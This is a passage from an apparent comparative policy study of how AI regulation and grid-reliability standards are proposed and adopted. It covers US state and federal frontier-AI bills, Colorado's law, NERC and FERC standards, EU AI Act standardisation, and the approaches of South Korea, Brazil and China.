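|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in revenue | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
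| Deadline for imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest fine | Share of training costs | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per day |

The federal draft also uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53 to define a catastrophic risk. Congress's drafters very likely started from California's law and added outside verification, which Wiener had been unable to get past the governor. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law with transparency and incident-reporting duties, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes mandatory transparency as the right place to start.

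Legislators may have copied SB 53 because a governor had already signed it and the companies found it acceptable, so convergence does not prove that the states found the best rule. Every version became weaker before a governor approved it, so nobody has yet tried SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado moved much faster than California. Legislators introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, 37 days later. The law covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, for example on jobs, loans and housing. Developers and the companies that used their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the companies using high-risk systems would also have had to assess their effects. The duties were due to apply on 1 February 2026.

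Polis had doubts when he signed the bill and urged legislators to improve it before then. In the spring of 2025 they failed to agree on changes. At a special session in August, members introduced several competing bills, could not settle on one, and postponed the law to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The next month legislators replaced the law with a narrower one that applies from January 2027.

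The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Its main requirements are that companies tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in a decision, explain unfavorable results, and let people correct wrong data and request human review. The woman with the wrong credit score would get an explanation and could request a human review, which is more than she would have had without the law. But she could no longer count on the lender having checked the system for bias beforehand.

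The GAVEL amendment stops Colorado's leaders from killing a bill without a vote, so the state's system is about as far from having a sole proposer as any in this comparison. This openness did not give Colorado a workable law sooner. An office that had to consult businesses and assess costs before proposing anything might have found the problems before the vote. But the Commission spent years preparing the AI Act, and the EU still postponed the Act's duties on much the same kinds of systems that Colorado's law covers. Colorado's experience supports careful preparation more than it supports giving one body the sole right to propose.

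### What a patchwork costs and teaches

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The burden of a patchwork depends on how many companies it affects and how much the rules conflict. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said that the bill focused on a "handful of companies". These are some of the richest companies in the world, and the state laws have similar requirements. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet both New York's deadline and California's 15-day deadline. It may have to fill in two forms and deal with two authorities, but this nuisance gives it little reason to stop building models.

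The problem is more serious for laws like Colorado's. A small company that screens job applicants in 20 states could face 20 definitions of a high-risk system, and it could not always satisfy them all by following the strictest, as it could with deadlines. The case for preemption is therefore stronger for everyday uses of AI than for frontier safety. The June draft instead preempted state laws on developing models and left laws on their use alone. This has a legal rationale, because models cross state lines while employers and landlords operate locally. But the draft would have removed the state laws that were easiest to comply with together.

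The costs have to be weighed against what legislators learn from one another. California showed that developers could publish safety frameworks, and Colorado showed other states which duties companies would fight hardest. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will also affect AI governance elsewhere. States can keep learning this way only if they remain free to pass new laws. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. All three December bills would set such a minimum, so a company would still face several sets of rules, but a weak federal law would not override a stronger state one.

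However, states will be slow to learn whether their most important rules work, because catastrophes are rare and a few years without one will not show whether a rule prevented one. States can find out fairly quickly whether a reporting form works or an audit is affordable, but not whether a safety framework would stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

### Lobbying in both arenas

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz openly opposed SB 1047. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after the August amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. That bill left out the duties in SB 1047 that companies disliked most, as industry wanted. But the governor's experts had also recommended transparency, and the public got a law that it would otherwise not have had. The evidence for industry influence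 is therefore clearer than the evidence for capture.

In Washington, companies can write a bill and look for a member of Congress to introduce it. Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal AI law to lawmakers, and *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Within days Anthropic said that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Critics could easily find the draft's weak points because they had a rival bill to compare it with. In Brussels, companies send position papers to the Commission, and outsiders have no official draft to compare them with until the Commission publishes its proposal.

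But the comparison was possible only because someone leaked the text. Companies that prefer no federal rule need only persuade a few leaders not to schedule a vote. The 2026 record does not show that lobbying explains Johnson's decision, which also matched his stated views and the president's.

An industry can also spend money against legislators who propose bills. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Where any legislator may propose a law, an industry cannot prevent every bill from being introduced, but campaigning against one sponsor may discourage others.

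## Technical bodies with the sole right to draft: grid reliability and AI standards

In the United States, the companies that run the power grid help draft the safety rules they must obey. They do so through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organization. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, decides whether NERC's drafts become binding, but may not write its own. In Europe, two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, similarly draft the technical standards for the AI Act.

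### How a grid standard becomes binding

The American grid had only voluntary reliability standards when a blackout on 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the US and Canada. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) notes that draft bills had proposed a mandatory system as early as 1998. Congress created one only after the blackout, by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005. FERC chose NERC as the drafting body in 2006.

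Section 215, as set out in the U.S. Code, allows FERC to approve a standard that it finds reasonable and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. It may also order NERC to submit a draft on "a specific matter". An approved standard binds the companies that own and run the grid, and violations can cost them more than $1 million a day. By March 2014, NERC's standards filled 1,778 pages, according to Energy Policy Update (2014), a blog on energy regulation.

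FERC therefore decides under a closed rule, as Oregon's voters did, but it can also order NERC to submit a proposal, and NERC may not refuse. Oregon's voters could not require a proposal, and the European Commission may refuse Parliament's requests for one.

### The industry ballot

A team made up mostly of engineers from power companies and grid operators writes each draft. People and organizations with an interest in the grid then vote on it in ten groups called segments. Owners of transmission lines, owners of power plants, large consumers, small consumers and government regulators each have their own segment.

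At least three-quarters of those who signed up for the ballot must take part, and the draft needs two-thirds support. NERC calculates support as

S = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where yᵢ is the share of yes votes in segment i and wᵢ is the segment's weight. A segment with ten or more votes has a weight of 1. A smaller one gets a tenth of that for each vote, so that two or three people cannot count for as much as a hundred companies.

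Suppose four segments of power companies each have at least ten voters, 55 percent of whom vote yes, and two consumer segments each have five voters, who all vote yes. Support is then (4 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.5) / (4 + 2 × 0.5), or 64 percent. The draft fails even though a majority in every segment voted for it. A company that owns lines and power plants and also sells electricity can vote in several segments, so large utilities have more influence than any single segment's weight suggests.

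If the draft passes, NERC's board, whose trustees are independent of the industry, adopts it and sends it to FERC. So FERC normally receives only standards that a large majority approved in the industry ballot.

NERC's voters could have blocked FERC's orders by repeatedly rejecting the standards that FERC had ordered. In 2010 FERC told NERC to fix this problem. Under the resulting rule, NERC's board can call a technical conference and hold another ballot that needs only 60 percent approval. If that ballot fails, the board can still send FERC a draft. The board first used the rule in August 2024, after voters had rejected a standard to keep solar, wind and battery plants connected during grid disturbances. FERC had ordered NERC to submit that standard by November.

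### Cold weather: ten years from blackout to standard

In early February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest, and about 4.4 million customers lost power at some point. Most of the Texas electricity market is outside FERC's control, but section 215 applies there too. In August, FERC and NERC staff reported jointly that sensors, pipes and valves had frozen because plant owners had not insulated or heated them well enough. After similar failures in 1989, Texas regulators had recommended better protection but had not required it, and many owners had let it lapse.

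FERC and NERC staff recommended that plant owners prepare for winter and suggested how. FERC did not order a standard, and NERC published a voluntary guideline. Another cold spell strained the grid in January 2018. A second joint staff report, in July 2019, recommended considering a mandatory standard, and NERC then began work on one.

It had not finished when a much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and at least 210 died, according to the staffs' later report. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards in June 2021, and FERC approved them in August, ten and a half years after the 2011 blackouts. The standards required owners to have a winter plan, inspect their freeze protection and train their staff, but set no temperature down to which a plant had to keep running.

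A stricter version added such a temperature. It required new plants to run in cold that only 0.2 percent of winter hours since 2000 had fallen below. But owners could exempt themselves by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint. FERC approved this version in February 2023 but ordered NERC to tighten the exemption. FERC found NERC's next version still too vague, but approved it in June 2024 and ordered further changes. It approved the third version in September 2025.

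### Physical security: a draft in 77 days

On 16 April 2013, attackers with rifles fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility, PG&E, avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. Inside Energy & Environment's *FERC Acknowledges Physical Security Risks to Bulk Power System and Begins Development* (2014) reports that the nature of the attack was not widely known at first, and quotes a former FERC official who called it the most significant act of domestic terrorism ever against the grid.

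FERC took no immediate regulatory action, as the law firm Van Ness Feldman notes. It acted after press reports in early 2014 alarmed the public and senators wrote to FERC and NERC on 7 February. On 7 March it gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard. The standard would require companies to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them, and write and carry out a plan to protect them.

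NERC planned to shorten its usual drafting and balloting periods, according to Van Ness Feldman. It submitted the standard on 23 May, 13 days before the deadline (FERC, *Physical Security Reliability Standard*, 2014). FERC approved it on 20 November (Energy Policy Update, *FERC adopts grid physical security*, 2014).

| | Cold weather | Physical security |
|---|---|---|
| Event | February 2011 | 16 April 2013 |
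| First official response | Staff recommendations, August 2011 | FERC order, 7 March 2014 |
| Standard sent to FERC | June 2021 | 23 May 2014 |
| FERC approval | August 2021 | 20 November 2014 |
| From event to approval | 10 years and 6 months | 19 months |

### What the order to draft changed

The order clearly sped up the drafting. NERC took 77 days to submit a standard on physical security, but submitted one on cold weather almost ten years after the first staff report. But physical security meant protecting a few large transmission facilities from gunmen, whereas winter rules affect power plants all over the country, and many of their owners would have to pay for new equipment. NERC would probably have needed more than 77 days to write a good cold-weather standard, but it is unlikely to have needed ten years.

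FERC had the same power to order a draft in 2011 but did not use it. After the Metcalf attack, it took almost 11 months to order a standard, longer than NERC and FERC then took to write and approve it. Only NERC can propose the text of a standard, but it cannot keep a subject off the agenda by itself, because FERC can order a draft. Cold weather stayed off the agenda for years because NERC did not draft a standard and FERC did not order one.

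FERC has less control over what the draft contains. If no standard is in force, FERC, like any voter under a closed rule, does better by approving a weak draft than by sending it back. It usually approves the draft and orders changes in the same decision, so that it gets the weak standard at once and can keep asking for more. It did this with the physical security standard, telling NERC to remove the word "widespread", which could have let companies overlook some critical facilities. With the cold-weather exemption, this approach took two and a half years after the first approval to produce an acceptable text.

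A deadline can also affect industry's access to the regulator. The American Security Project, a think tank, called the 90-day order "somewhat unique" and pointed out that companies could not discuss their concerns with FERC while NERC was drafting. Federal rules restrict private contacts with an agency on a matter it will have to decide. Companies still had seats on the drafting team and votes in the ballot.

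The delay in setting a cold-weather standard suited plant owners who did not want to pay for winter protection, and the public bore much of the cost in 2021. That meets part of the test for capture. A researcher would still have to show that the industry's own actions kept the guideline voluntary, using evidence such as committee minutes and companies' comments from 2011 to 2019. The researcher would also have to explain why FERC did not order a standard, since the industry ballot could not have stopped it.

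### AI standards: a request and a missed deadline

CEN and CENELEC bring together Europe's national standards bodies and write standards for products such as toys, lifts and electrical equipment. Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only the essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this model for high-risk systems. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, but does not specify how to measure it.

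A company that follows the relevant standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asks for the standard and, if it finds the finished text satisfactory, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only after that. Companies may ignore the standard and prove their compliance in another way, but that is harder and less certain. The standards don't cover the duties of providers of general-purpose models, who can use the code of practice.

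CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had finished the AI Act, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials checked all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The deadline passed without a finished standard. The Commission replaced the request with an updated one in 2025.

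In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two of them:

- A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see them for final comments.
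- If a draft did well in the public enquiry, in which national bodies and others comment on it, there would be no final formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A drawback of the second measure is that if a consumer group finds a mistake during the enquiry, companies may still get the presumption of conformity from the uncorrected text until a new version comes out.

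The first standard, EN 18286, sets out how a provider should organize its quality management, including its procedures for meeting the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission's decision accepting it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The decision appeared almost 41 months after the first request, while Parliament and the Council took 37 months to negotiate and adopt the AI Act itself.

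A company can use EN 18286 to show that its procedures are sound, but not that its system is accurate or hard to hack. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging by AI systems, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, were still drafts in July 2026. As of early December, EN 18286 appears to be the only standard that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so the rest are likely to miss the end-of-year target or only just meet it.

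Lawmakers gave the missing standards as a reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The Act's timetable depended on the work of CEN and CENELEC, which have no vote on EU legislation. Nothing suggests that they were slow on purpose, but a company that wanted more time had less reason to help them finish. In the July revision, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws. These are supposed to build on AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

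### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. The public cannot see a list of these experts or the agendas and minutes of their meetings. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs that person. Seven Commission officials may attend as observers to explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write any of the text.

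Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the experts' affiliations published and wanted consultants to name the clients they represented. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This does not settle the matter, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check the figures without a login to the platform that holds the results.

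Groups that represent other interests do hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which speaks for small companies, chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286 and is also responsible for the standard on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on making the process more inclusive, and the consumer organization ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for their work on standards of all kinds. The Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part.

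The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the drafting and reviews the substance of each standard before accepting it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. In April she had pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice requires public access to finished standards but has not ruled on access to the minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

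Without those documents, nobody outside the committee can compare each change in the text with what companies had asked for, as critics of the AI omnibus did. In the public enquiry, outsiders see a complete draft, but not which alternatives the experts rejected or who opposed them.

### Common specifications, the Commission's fallback

Unlike FERC, the Commission can write the rules itself if the drafting body fails. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it may adopt "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a standard. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that does not meet the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. Even then, it can act only if no suitable standard is in force or expected within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC could therefore miss their deadline and still keep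 the Commission from stepping in by plausibly promising a standard soon.

In its February reply the Commission said it was "aware and concerned" about the delay and had urged the two bodies to act. It was not planning any common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It might also issue guidance to fill the gaps, which would help companies but would not give them the presumption of conformity.

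The fallback of common specifications could be useful even if the Commission never used it. If the Commission could write a strict specification within a few months, it would have no reason to accept a weak standard, but if the experts know it does not want to write one, they can take their time and offer a weak text. There is no evidence on whether the fallback influenced the emergency measures of October 2025.

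The Commission has some reason to hesitate. A rival text could confuse companies that have invested in a coming standard. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from National Board of Trade Sweden, points to unresolved copyright questions. It also warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reforms its general rules on standards could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

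The Commission proposed that reform on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other standards organizations contribute. The last change could matter most, because CEN and CENELEC would face competition as drafters. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the proposal, and even four years is a long time for an AI standard.

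### The case for letting operators draft

The people who run a complex system usually know most about how it fails. Grid engineers know which substations a region cannot lose. A badly written rule could cause an outage, for example by disconnecting power plants at the wrong moment. For this reason, section 215 requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. Companies may also follow a rule more readily if their own engineers helped write it.

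The Commission defends industry's role in AI standards in much the same way. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers and leave the committee without much of the expertise it needs. That is a fair objection to excluding these experts, but not to publishing who employs them, since the committee would lose much less expertise that way.

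Industry expertise also does not guarantee that a text serves the law's purpose. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed in 2023, and adopting it could have saved years. The Commission rejected it for the quality management requirement because its concept of risk was too different from the AI Act's. International management standards generally treat risk as anything that could affect an organization's objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights, and it took officials with a public mandate to insist on the difference. A company could manage risks to its own objectives very well and still sell a recruitment tool that discriminates.

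By August 2011 engineers knew what had frozen at the Texas power plants and how to protect it. Some owners already did so, but the others had no duty to. The operators' knowledge is a good reason to let them write the first draft of a technical rule. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide whether or when there should be a rule, because that also depends on how much the public is willing to pay to avoid a disaster.

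## South Korea, Brazil and China: other divisions of the right to propose

The EU and the United States differ in more than who may propose a law. The United States has the filibuster and 50 state legislatures, while EU proposals need support among 27 governments. Any of these differences could explain why their AI rules differ. South Korea, Brazil and China divide the right of initiative in other ways, which helps to separate its effects from those of other institutions. In South Korea both the government and legislators may introduce bills. Brazilian legislators may propose most laws, but the constitution reserves some for the president. In China one regulator, together with other ministries, drafts and issues binding AI rules without a vote in the legislature.

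| | First text | Adopted or issued | In force | Months from first text to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | July 2020 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 53 |
| Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338 | May 2023 | By the Senate only, 10 December 2024 | – | No law after 43 |
| China's generative-AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 37 |

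China's measures rank below laws, so their speed is easier to compare with that of rulemaking by an American agency than with that of the laws in the other three rows. Of those three laws, the EU's, which only the Commission could propose, passed fastest. But the Korean count includes several years of failed attempts, while the EU count leaves out the wait for the Commission to make a proposal.

### South Korea: 19 bills merged into one law

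A South Korean legislator needs the support of nine colleagues to introduce a bill. The first bill for a general AI law reached the National Assembly in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026), and others followed. A subcommittee merged seven of them in February 2023, but the full Assembly never voted on the merged bill, and the bills lapsed when its term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly received 19 AI bills in its first six months.

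Korean committees can combine rival bills into one text that replaces the originals. According to the law firm Yulchon, the science and technology committee unanimously approved a merged AI bill on 26 November 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee followed on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* reports that 260 of 264 lawmakers voted in favor. The vote came little more than three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law.

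The merger is good evidence that lawmaking can stay coherent when many legislators propose bills. Nineteen competing bills could have produced several overlapping laws, or a stalemate like the one in Colorado's special session. Instead, a committee combined them, as the Commission does in Brussels, but after legislators had introduced their own texts. However, a committee that can merge bills can also fail to act on them, as happens in Congress.

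The record is weaker evidence about speed. The second attempt took under seven months, but legislators had already been arguing about the subject for four years. The government had also been promoting a law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. With 260 of 264 legislators voting the same way, it probably mattered little who wrote the first draft.

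Part of the reason for this agreement is that the Act supports research, data infrastructure and startups as well as imposing duties. A bill containing only duties might have been harder to pass. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes the bipartisan support as overwhelming despite the political turmoil.

### What the Korean Act requires

The Act puts duties on generative AI, on "high-impact" systems in fields such as hiring, lending and health care, and on the most heavily trained systems. For the last group, the government set the threshold by decree at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53 and ten times the EU's. Developers above it must:

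- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents
- send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT

Under the Korean Act, developers of frontier AI do not need an outside audit or permission to release a model. The highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and for frontier systems it applies only if the developer disobeys an order to correct a violation. Fines in New York and the EU can be many times higher. The Korean fine would matter little to a developer with billions in revenue, which would worry more about an order to stop or correct a service.

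The government has suspended even these fines for the Act's first year, to give companies time to adjust. The suspension is due to end in January 2027. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency duties such as marking AI-generated content, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Companies were also still unsure which systems count as high-impact. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports criticism from November that the Act leaves unclear who bears which duties, and that victims have too little redress when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

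On 8 December the newspaper Electronic Times reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, had asked the government to extend the suspension because the detailed criteria were not settled. Small companies and startups also said they were not ready. European companies made much the same arguments for postponing the AI Act's duties. In Korea, though, the executive can decide not to collect fines without anyone having to propose a law.

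Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has praised the first year's emphasis on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). A year of warnings makes sense when hundreds of companies are asking what the rules mean, so industry's approval does not prove regulatory capture. A second extension without a date for the missing criteria would be more suspicious, especially if it also covered the few large developers, who can afford to work out what the law requires.

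The Assembly can revise the Act quickly. It passed a first amendment at the end of December 2025, three weeks before the Act took effect, by merging nine bills into one, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). But the amendment mostly gave a legal basis to things the government had already announced. For example, it renamed the national AI committee and widened its mandate, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains. Further provisions took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the news site Edaily. They direct public bodies to give AI products priority when buying, and they support people who have difficulty using AI. Legislators were free to propose stricter rules in these months, but the changes that passed promoted AI or adjusted its administration.

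### Brazil: who may create a regulator

Article 61 of Brazil's constitution lets any member of Congress propose a law, along with the president, the highest courts and citizens. But only the president can propose laws on some subjects, including those that create or abolish ministries and other bodies of the public administration, under a clause quoted in *Limites da iniciativa parlamentar sobre políticas públicas*, a study published by the Senate. This keeps Congress from reorganizing the executive against the president's will.

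Brazil's Supreme Court reads the clause fairly narrowly. Legislators may propose a law that costs the government money, as long as it doesn't change the structure or duties of executive bodies. If it does, the law has a *vício de iniciativa*, a defect of initiative, and the Court can strike down the defective part even if the president has signed the law.

This complicates AI regulation, because somebody has to enforce the rules. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced PL 2338 in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of jurists. The bill's duties for companies, which depend on how risky a system is, raise no problem under Article 61. But it also sets up a national system of AI regulation, in which existing agencies such as the central bank supervise their own sectors. According to ANPD (2024), an early Senate draft from April 2024 let the executive choose the authority that would coordinate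 them. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, argued that it was best suited to the job. The bill that the Senate passed names the ANPD, and so gives an executive agency new duties that the president had not proposed.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a second bill, PL 6237, on 8 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Brazil*). Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2026) states that the government did this to avoid a defect of initiative. The committee supports the general design of both bills and is asking for a seat on one of the new advisory bodies. In their explanatory memorandum, the ministers present the bill as a way for the executive to organize itself for the tasks that PL 2338 will give it, and they do not mention a defect.

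### How the president's bill changed the design

Under the Senate's bill, PL 2338, the ANPD coordinates the system. The government's bill, PL 6237, would add a council above the ANPD, consisting of its head and up to five ministers. The council would approve guidelines that the ANPD and the sector regulators must carry out. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the text of PL 6237 for the Brazilian bar institute.

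A president who wants more political control over AI regulation can therefore use the reserved initiative to propose it. Congress may amend the president's bill but cannot add spending to it, so the president holds less power than an Oregon school board did, but more than an ordinary legislator. If the president had sent no bill, Congress could still have passed the duties for companies, but without a regulator whose powers were safe from challenge in court.

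PL 6237 would create a small right of initiative, since only the sector regulators, the ANPD and the council could formally propose adding a new use of AI to the high-risk list. Anyone else would have to ask one of them to act. Before a change, the regulator would have to analyze its effects and hear the businesses and groups affected. If patients' groups wanted stricter rules for software that decides who gets a hospital bed, and the health regulator ignored them, they could turn to the council. The council could require the regulator to open a review but apparently not to reach a particular result, which resembles FERC's power to order a draft from NERC. Congress could also add the use by passing a law.

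The reservation has so far made the legislation less coherent. Congress has two bills that each create a system abbreviated SIA, but with a different body at the top. Unless the bills are reconciled before either takes effect, the ANPD will be the lead authority under one law and answer to a council of ministers under the other.

### Why Brazil still has no AI law

The Senate approved PL 2338 on 10 December 2024, after considering nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows that the bill reached the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee, which held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

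In June 2026 Motta postponed the vote, saying that the Chamber was still working on its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). One reason to want a deal is that if the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot write new ones. The Senate therefore has the final say on PL 2338, while the Chamber would have it on the president's bill, because presidential bills start in the Chamber.

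By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October, PL 2338 was still in the Chamber with 37 other bills attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still there on 23 November, and the president's bill does not appear to have passed either.

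The reserved initiative can explain only part of this delay. The Chamber waited almost nine months for the president's bill, and deputies may have been reluctant to vote on a system that the courts could strike down. But another year has passed since then, and the election, copyright and organized opposition explain that year better.

Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, describes a group of deputies aligned with the large platforms who have delayed both PL 2338 and a competition bill for digital markets. The government had sent the competition bill, but it came off the agenda in November, on the day the Chamber was due to vote. A president's right to propose has little effect unless somebody is willing to schedule the vote, as American sponsors have also found.

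Opponents of the technology companies have complained of lobbying at every stage. In 2024 Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, attributed a failed committee vote in the Senate to pressure from technology firms and the National Confederation of Industry, and to right-wing resistance. Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*, summarize a seminar held in Fortaleza a year later. The head of a group for social rights in AI said there that companies had used legislators to hollow out the bill, and another speaker wanted a vote before the election year to limit lobbying.

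These accounts come from one side, and Nikolas Ferreira, one of the most active deputies against the competition bill, says he is defending free speech. The successive Senate texts are public, so a researcher could check how far the bill moved toward what companies asked for. Some requests are already on record, including an amendment, described in a rapporteur's report from the Senado Federal, that would have given business confederations three seats in the regulatory system. The delay in the Chamber leaves no such record, but it has been the more effective tactic, since there is still no law after two years.

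### China: a regulator that writes and issues its own rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and invited comments until 10 May. The CAC and six other agencies published the final Interim Measures on 13 July (Cai and Zhu, 2023, *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*). The measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls this unusually quick. For comparison, the July FRONTIER text would have given an American regulator 180 days to write its rules.

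Companies benefited considerably from those three months. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) lists several requirements that were dropped, and a comparison of the draft and final texts shows that others were weakened.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developing and using products that serve the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
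| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Remove it promptly, fix the model and report it, with no fixed period for retraining |
| Users' real names | Providers must verify them | No such duty |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |
| Security assessment | For every service before launch | For services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
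| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | Removed |

The change on accuracy matters most in practice. Language models make mistakes, so under the draft a company could have broken the rules simply by offering a model. The final text also adds a section on support for the industry, as Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* points out. But output must still reflect "core socialist values" and may not call for the overthrow of the state.

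### Consultation, other ministries or the premier

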